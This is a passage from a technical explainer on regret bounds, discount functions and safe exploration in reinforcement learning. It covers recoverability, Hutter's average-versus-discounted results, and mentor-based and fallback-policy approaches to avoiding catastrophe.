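The shared t₀ is only for illustration. In reality, t₀ depends on the environment, the policy and the discount function, and for some combinations no t₀ exists.

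With a bounded or sublinear horizon, the third term and t₀ both become negligible relative to m as m grows, so the bound approaches ε per step. Since the argument works for every ε, regret per step goes to zero. With the linear horizon, the third term equals m(1 + ε)/ε, which is more than m for every ε. Regret cannot exceed m, so the lemma gives no information in this case.

### Weights that are zero or oscillate

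Leike and colleagues list three ways in which the theorem can fail if the discount function violates their conditions. A bandit with one arm that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0 is enough to show two of them. Past pulls don't affect later rewards in this bandit, so it is recoverable under every discount function.

Suppose the weights are 0.99^t at odd steps and zero at even steps. An agent that pulls the good arm at odd steps and the bad arm at even steps has a gap of zero, because the rewards it loses have zero weight. Its regret is m/2 for every even m.

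Positive weights don't prevent this if they oscillate strongly enough. If the weight at even steps is 0.99^t/t instead of zero, the even steps carry at most about 1/t of the remaining weight from step t onwards. The same agent's gap therefore goes to zero and it is strongly asymptotically optimal, but it still loses 1 at every even step. The horizon is bounded here, so the failure comes entirely from the oscillating weights.

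### One experiment as long as a life

In the third case on the list, the horizon grows linearly. Leike and colleagues reason that the agent might infinitely often spend a constant fraction of its effective horizon exploring, and that each such phase adds regret equal to a constant fraction of the total so far.

In the same bandit, suppose an agent pulls the good arm for 500,000 steps and then pulls the bad arm until step 1,000,000. This experiment loses 500,000 in reward, half of what the agent could have earned by then. An agent with γ = 0.99 that explored for one effective horizon at that age would lose 299, or 0.03 per cent of a million steps. An agent with the sublinear horizon would lose about 6,000, or 0.6 per cent. These two shares shrink as the agent ages, but with a linear horizon the share stays at a half if each experiment lasts as long as the agent's life before it. Leike gives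 the same reason why weak asymptotic optimality is impossible under a linear horizon.

This argument is incomplete for regret, however, because regret and optimality in mean are both expectations. If the agent is certain to carry out the experiment, its gap at the start is about 1/2, since half of its remaining weight falls on the next 500,000 steps. An agent that keeps doing this is not optimal in mean, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the agent carries out the experiment only with probability p, its expected gap beforehand is about p/2, and its expected loss, as a share of a million steps, is also p/2. Optimality in mean requires p to go to zero, which makes the expected loss negligible too.

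Leike and colleagues give no worked example in which a linear horizon makes the theorem's conclusion fail. An earlier comparison of discounted and average reward shows why such an example may not exist.

### When average and discounted reward agree

Hutter took a single infinite sequence of rewards and asked when its average reward from step 1 to step m, as m grows, has the same limit as its normalised discounted value from step t onwards, as t grows. He proved that the two limits are equal if both exist and the discount weights never increase.

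Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on the ratio Γ_t/γ_t, which he calls the quasi-horizon. This is the number of steps that would use up the remaining weight if the weight per step stayed at γ_t. It is 100 for γ_t = 0.99^t, about 2√t for e^(−√t)/√t, t + 1 for 1/(t(t+1)), and about t ln t for 1/(t ln² t).

The table shows the limits of the two measures for three sequences of ones and zeros. If a measure doesn't converge, the entry gives the range over which it keeps oscillating.

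| Rewards | Average | 0.99^t | e^(−√t)/√t | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/(t ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.497 to 0.503 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second row, each run is longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of the whole history, so the average converges. After about 45,000 steps, the runs are longer than the 299-step horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99, which still sees either almost all ones or almost all zeros. In the third row, each run is about as long as everything before it, so the average keeps oscillating. If an agent's horizon grows faster than linearly, it covers more and more of these runs, and the agent's value converges to 1/2 even though the average never converges.

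Hutter proved that, in general, if the quasi-horizon grows linearly or faster, a limit for the average guarantees the same limit for the discounted value. The converse holds if the quasi-horizon grows linearly or more slowly. Neither condition can be weakened, because for every discount function that violates one of them, some reward sequence breaks the corresponding guarantee. Linear growth is therefore the only case in which each limit exists exactly when the other does. Hutter recommends weights proportional to 1/t² because they produce linear growth and need no preselected time-scale.

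The condition that the weights never increase matters here as well, even if they change smoothly. With the weights (2 + cos(π√(2t)))/t², the peaks and troughs keep in step with the runs in the second row. The discounted value then settles at 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, while the average settles at 1/2. (Hutter's printed value, 1/2 − 1/π, is too low. The factor in front of 1/t² averages 2 − 2/π over the runs of ones and 2 + 2/π over the runs of zeros, so the ones carry a share (2 − 2/π)/4 of the weight.)

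### Extending the theorem to linear horizons

Leike and colleagues adapted their lemma from Hutter's proof that discounted value determines average reward. Both proofs combine discounted sums in the same way, and both must bound the effect of rewards after step m, whose weight under the discount 1/(t(t+1)) is exactly m. In Hutter's proof, the value from step m + 1 is within ε of its limit, so the error from those rewards is at most εm. In the lemma, the rival's value is only known not to be much higher than π's. It may be much lower, so the proof allows m for those rewards instead of εm.

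Recoverability can supply the missing half of the argument. If the rival follows its own policy up to step m and then switches to the optimal discounted policy, the regret at step m doesn't change, because all the rewards that count have already arrived. From step m + 1, the rival's expected value is the expected optimal value after its past, which recoverability keeps close to the expected optimal value after π's past. π can't do better than the optimal value, so the rival's value can no longer fall far below π's.

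If the difference in value at step m + 1 is less than ε in both directions, the bound becomes

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + 2ε × Γ_(m+1)/γ_m.

For the linear horizon, the last term is 2εm. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the bound is about 159,500, or 16 per cent of m instead of 2,106 per cent. The bound per step approaches 3ε as m grows, and ε can be as small as one likes, so regret is sublinear under the discount function 1/(t(t+1)) too, contrary to the warning by Leike and colleagues. The same holds for any positive, never-increasing discount function whose horizon grows at most linearly, so the result for Thompson sampling extends to these functions.

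The result covers only expected regret, so it doesn't rule out the recurring bad stretches of the coin-tosser in the section on guarantees.

Beyond linear growth, the theorem is false. Take the discount function 1/(t ln² t), for which Γ_t is about 1/ln t, and let an agent in the two-armed bandit pull the bad arm from step T to step 2T for T = 10^6, 10^12, 10^24 and so on, doubling the exponent each time. When a bad stretch begins, it takes up about

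1 − ln T/ln(2T)

of the remaining weight, which is 4.8 per cent at T = 10^6 and 2.4 per cent at T = 10^12. Later stretches add little, so the gap goes to zero and the agent is strongly optimal. But at the end of every stretch it has lost at least half of what it could have earned. Such an agent looks so far ahead that wasting a period as long as its whole life hardly affects its value.

### A horizon that grows, but not too fast

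Recoverability also sets a lower limit on the horizon. Suppose an agent starts in a town where it earns 1/2 per step. It could earn 1 per step in another town, but walking between the towns takes 100 steps, with no reward along the way. The agent knows all this. The world is communicating, so no mistake is permanent.

With γ = 0.99, setting out has a value of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and staying has a value of 0.5. The agent therefore stays forever, and its regret after m steps is m/2 − 100 for m ≥ 200. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the world violates the recoverability assumption under this discount function. The optimal value is 1 for an agent already in the better town, but 0.5 for one that has followed the optimal policy from the start.

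As the agent's horizon grows, the walk eventually becomes worthwhile. With the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the agent sets out at about step 5,300, and its total regret never exceeds about 2,650. With the linear horizon, it sets out at step 241 and loses a total of 120 by waiting.

The published theorem therefore needs a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age, and to cover all finite weakly communicating worlds, the horizon must also grow without limit. Leike and colleagues give e^(−√t)/√t as a discount function that meets both conditions. The extension above also allows linear growth. Geometric discounting has the smallest bound in the first table, but that bound applies to the fewest worlds. It holds in a bandit, where there is nothing to recover from, but not in a world where a mistake always sets the agent back by the same number of steps.

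### What the theorem leaves open

The lemma is explicit once t₀ is known, but the theorem does not specify how large t₀ is. Its size depends on how fast the environment allows recovery and how fast the agent learns, and the agent knows neither. Leike and colleagues attribute the missing rate to their weak assumptions about the class of environments.

Some classes of recoverable worlds have no common rate. Suppose an agent has a safe button that gives 1/2 and two keys that give nothing. Entering a secret code of n key presses permanently raises the safe button's reward to 1, and the agent can try any number of codes. The class contains one such world for every code of every length. Under a growing horizon, each of these worlds is recoverable because the agent can always enter the right code in n steps.

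With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion codes, and the agent can complete at most a million of them in a million steps. For at least one code, the agent's chance of finding it in that time is less than one in a million. A rival that knew the code would have earned 999,960, while the agent can expect little more than 500,000, so its regret is about half a unit per step. For any longer period, a longer code has the same effect. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in each of these worlds, but there is no number of steps by which its regret per step is small in all of them.

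Narrower classes of environments do allow bounds on how fast regret grows. Leike and colleagues cite a 2013 result for an agent with a countable list of ways to summarise its history as a state, one of which turns the world into a weakly communicating Markov decision process. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's regret after m steps grows no faster than m^(2/3), which is 1 per cent of m after a million steps and 0.1 per cent after a billion.

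The theorem also gives no guarantee when the environment is not recoverable, and the agent may be unable to test recoverability safely. A world with one fatal action can look exactly like a recoverable world until the agent takes that action. Optimality in mean gives the agent no reason to avoid it, as the section on traps explained.

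## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

If an agent may meet a fatal action that it cannot recognise, its choice between the two doors is final, and any guarantee has to drop one of the argument's other premises. A helper who knows which door is fatal can tell the agent before it chooses. Theorists can lower the standard by comparing the agent with the best it could have expected under its own prior, instead of with an agent that knew which door was safe. Or the designer can rule out one of the two worlds in advance, for example by giving the agent a policy known to be safe.

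### A mentor who does the exploring

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies the mentor might follow. Each prior must include the true environment or policy and leave only a finite amount of information to gain.

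The rule for deferring resembles Inq's rule for exploring. Mentee defers with probability

β_t = sum over m and k of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m).

Here G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from the next m steps under the mentor's control. For each m, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and the designer chooses the constant η. Inq uses the gain from the most informative plan it can find, whereas Mentee uses the gain from what it thinks the mentor would do. If Mentee thinks the mentor would never jump off a cliff, it doesn't count what it would learn from a jump.

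Mentee defers less over time because it runs out of things to learn from the mentor. Suppose it starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and η is 1. Whenever Mentee expects a single step under the mentor to yield at least 0.2 bits, the m = 1 term alone makes it defer with probability at least 0.1, so its expected gain is at least 0.02 bits. It cannot expect to gain more than 10 bits in total, so it can expect at most 500 such steps.

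Cohen and colleagues prove that β_t goes to zero with probability 1. They also prove that in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as if it handed control to the mentor for good. Like Inq's guarantee, both theorems require a bounded horizon, because each agent's predictions become accurate only over a fixed number of steps.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while deferring to the mentor at only about 6.7 per cent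 of steps.

Mentee's prior probably contributed to this result. It gave every cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, so Mentee had good reason not to enter unknown cells on its own. The traps also did their harm immediately, so planning six steps ahead was enough to account for them. The experiment doesn't show how Mentee would handle harm that appears much later.

The guarantee does not keep Mentee out of hell in the two-door example either. At the first step only k = 0 counts, so β is at most 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/36 + …, or about 0.645. Mentee therefore chooses for itself with probability at least 0.355. If it thinks the two worlds equally likely, it has no reason to prefer either door, and in at least one world it enters hell with probability at least 0.17. The theorem still holds in hell, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation, and no mentor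 can earn any reward there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may destroy itself while acting on mistaken beliefs.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Even small risks compound, so an agent that guesses 1,000 times, with a 1 per cent risk each time, has only a 0.004 per cent chance of survival. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn without danger present, the agent can make both its excess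 risk and its rate of asking go to zero.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, introduced in the section on traps, extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The world is a Markov decision process without restarts. It may have infinitely many states, including some from which the agent cannot return. At each step the agent sees its state and may ask the mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, so regret includes the mistake that Mentee's guarantee leaves out.

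With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same one twice, so it has to transfer advice from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers and assume local generalisation, which means that if the agent does in state s what the mentor would do in state s′, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own action in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Their example is an X-ray, where advice about a 3 mm spot should nearly fit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the description has to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far its current state is from those in which it has asked for advice.

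The agent then repeats these moves:

1. It predicts the mentor's action with an ordinary learning algorithm, trained on earlier answers.
2. If the mentor has advised the same action in a stored state within a distance ε, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it asks, follows the advice, and stores the state and the answer.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random, so that its predictions keep improving. These predictions are rarely wrong, and a wrong one does little harm because the mentor has advised the same action in a similar situation.

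For n = 1, L = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, the proof sets ε to 0.001 and allows about 32 wrong predictions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each wrong prediction changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most 0.001. These errors at most add up, as with the chained predictions in the section on distant consequences, so the agent's history differs from the mentor's with a probability of at most about 0.032. If the histories differ, the agent loses at most a million steps of reward, so its regret is at most about 32,000, or 3.2 per cent of T.

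Plaut and colleagues prove that this link between safety and reward holds in general. They split regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If an algorithm's total excess risk goes to zero as T grows for every definition of catastrophe, its regret is sublinear in every Markov decision process that satisfies their assumptions. Avoiding one particular catastrophe would not be enough, because an agent can stay alive and still earn no reward.

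The number of questions and the regret both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows the number of questions as a share of all steps.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Share at T = 10^6 | Share at T = 10^12 | T at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues concede that these bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large, because the agent has to ask questions throughout an n-dimensional space. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded advice could help a great deal. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and measures distances perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Finally, the agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. If states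 may come in any order, for example, some predictor must make only a limited number of mistakes on the class when it sees every answer.

A longer life makes this agent more cautious. With n = 1, raising T from 10^6 to 10^12 shrinks the distance within which a state counts as familiar from 0.001 to 0.000001. An early mistake can ruin the rest of the agent's life, so the total risk must fall as T grows. The basic algorithm requires T as an input, but standard methods remove this need by restarting it with longer and longer lifespans.

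### An adviser whom the agent can surpass

An agent that copies its mentor can't be expected to do better than the mentor. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can approach the best possible value even if its adviser does much worse, as long as the adviser is safe. At each step, the agent either acts for itself or lets the adviser act and observes the result. Kosoy calls an adviser ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that enters a trap and has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

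An adviser that acts at random is sane in a bandit, where no action can do lasting damage. Always delegating to it would be safe, but the agent's average reward would never improve. Kosoy's agent therefore uses the adviser mainly to find out which actions are safe. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the adviser behaves there. At regular intervals, the agent samples one hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that world. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it delegates.

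This solves the two-door problem. A sane adviser never takes the bad door, and each door is bad in one of the two possible worlds. Neither door therefore passes the check, so the agent delegates and the adviser opens the good one.

The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, since otherwise a nearly refuted one could force the agent to keep delegating. It may discard the true hypothesis by mistake, so it is not perfectly safe. Kosoy sets the threshold for discarding in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so such a mistake becomes less likely as γ approaches 1.

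For a fixed set of hypotheses, the agent loses normalised value of at most order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring all other factors, the loss and the number of delegations are 0.1 and 10 for γ = 0.9999, and 0.01 and 100 for γ = 0.99999999. A more patient agent delegates more times in total, but for a smaller share of its effective horizon.

The other factors in the bound are large, though. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, and the quantity that measures the loss from ordinary mistakes is 10. Even with Kosoy's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 3 × 10^12 steps. The algorithm must also be tuned to one value of γ in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose horizon grows as it ages. The worlds must have finitely many states, which the agent can observe.

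### What the helper has to know

Kosoy's adviser has to be right about the very long run. By Kosoy's test from the section on traps, an adviser who accepts a reward of 0.99 per step forever is not sane if 1,000 steps without reward would lead to 1 per step forever. If an action does harm only after a million steps, the adviser must avoid it even if nobody has lived long enough to see the harm. The theorem assumes that the adviser can do this but does not explain how.

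The mentors in the other two approaches don't have to meet such a standard, because the agent's performance is measured against theirs. Suppose that pressing a button adds half a unit of reward now but reduces all rewards to 0 after a million steps. A mentor who doesn't know about the delayed effect presses it, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues learns to do the same. The agent's regret is close to zero, because the mentor's rewards also fall to 0.

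A mentor can also protect an agent from dangers that the mentor doesn't understand. Cohen and colleagues compare Mentee with agents whose mentor can veto dangerous actions, and they think a veto is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated or unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. The same mentor might fail to veto that sequence if the agent attempted it, but would never begin it when choosing the actions.

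Plaut and colleagues' agent keeps this protection because its history over T steps is unlikely to differ from the mentor's. It is therefore at most slightly more likely than the mentor to meet any given disaster in that time, including one nobody has thought of. Mentee gradually loses the protection as it acts more on its own beliefs, which lets it outperform its mentor but also lets it carry out plans the mentor would never have considered.

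Copying a mentor works over long horizons because the agent doesn't have to predict distant consequences. It only has to take each next step with nearly the same probability as the mentor would. But a way of acting that people have followed for 1,000 steps without disaster may not be safe for a million. Somebody has to judge from general knowledge whether the mentor's habits are safe over the longer horizon.

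### The best policy under the agent's own prior

Without a helper, the agent can still aim for the highest expected value under its prior. It can meet this standard at every horizon, with or without traps. Averaging all the possible environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs, gives a single environment whose probabilities the agent knows. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy for that environment, so the agent can follow it from the first step without having to learn anything beforehand. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an optimal deterministic policy always exists, although finding it may take far more computation than any real agent has.

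Such an agent can decline a dangerous experiment. Take the button from the section on traps, which adds half a unit at once and after 100 steps changes the reward from 1/2 to 0 forever in the bad world, or to 1 forever in the good one. If the agent believes that it is in the bad world with probability q, pressing at once has a higher expected value than never pressing if

q < 1/2 + (1 − γ)/(2γ^100).

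For γ = 0.999, the right-hand side is about 0.5006. The agent leaves the button alone if it thinks the bad world is even slightly more likely than the good one, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent could not rule out pressing the button just because it is probably bad. A Bayes-optimal agent is cautious only about harm within its horizon, however. For γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is far above 1, so the agent presses the button whatever it believes.

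Critics answer that this standard is only as good as the prior. Suppose two agents with γ = 0.999 face the button in the bad world, one with q = 0.49 and the other with q = 0.51. The first presses it and loses about 0.45 of its normalised value, while the second loses nothing. Both are Bayes-optimal, and neither could have learned which prior was better without pressing the button. The dogmatic prior from the section on longer horizons is an extreme case, since it makes almost any habit optimal.

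With a longer horizon, the agent's choice depends more on what the prior predicts about the distant future. For the agent with γ = 0.9, what the prior predicts about rewards after the hundredth step makes almost no difference to the choice, but for γ = 0.999 it largely determines the choice.

With a sane adviser, Bayes-optimality can imply a guarantee about the actual world. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent considers Kosoy's N hypotheses equally likely and can choose to delegate to the adviser. The agent maximizes value averaged over the hypotheses, so its average loss is at most that of Kosoy's algorithm, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Its loss under any one hypothesis is at most N times its average loss, so that goes to zero too. Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations doesn't apply to the Bayes-optimal agent, which may delegate more often.

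Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent, who tries to give a child a world in which a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parent steps back, the child should have learned enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. In Bayesian terms, the mentor's protection lets the agent form better beliefs before it has to choose alone.

### A policy known to be safe

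The designer can also exclude some dangerous worlds in advance, commonly by assuming that the agent has a fallback policy that is safe in every world it might face. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes a group of methods that combine such a policy with a known safety margin and an upper limit on the harm at any one step. Suppose the agent's expected harm must stay below 0.5 per step, the fallback policy causes 0.4, and no action causes more than 1. The agent can then explore freely with probability 1/6 and use the fallback otherwise, because 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. With a smaller margin, it would have to explore less often. The calculation fails if a single exploratory action can cause unlimited harm.

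*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) analyses an agent that starts from a safe policy and learns over a series of episodes. The proof adds an artificial state that safe policies never enter, so adding it doesn't change their reward. The agent's regret then splits into a part related to the safe prior policy and the regret of learning in the modified process. The guarantee measures regret by episode, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns in one continuous run.

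Liaw and Plaut drop the limit on harm. In each round, their agent sees an input, described by n numbers, and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy is known to earn a positive reward at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. If the reward there is 0.5 and L = 0.1, the policy can't do harm within a distance of 5 and can lose at most 1 at a distance of 15. The agent can therefore explore outwards while its possible losses are still small.

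If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, their algorithm has sublinear regret. The region where it acts grows with T, because a larger single loss is tolerable over a longer lifetime. In the mentor setting of Plaut and colleagues, a longer lifetime made the agent more cautious. The results differ because here an action doesn't affect later inputs, so even a huge loss happens only once, whereas in a Markov decision process a mistake can reduce every later reward. As in the mentor setting, the regret bound becomes much weaker as n grows.

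Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms act this way when they begin by trying every arm once.

Even a cautious agent can fail if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose T = 1,000, L = 1 and every input is 1,000 away. In a good world the policy earns 1 everywhere, and in a bad world it earns 1 minus the distance. Acting once in the bad world loses 999, while never acting in the good world forfeits 1,000. The agent can avoid disaster by abstaining, but it then learns nothing about which world it is in, so whatever it does, its expected regret is at least about 500 in one of the two worlds.
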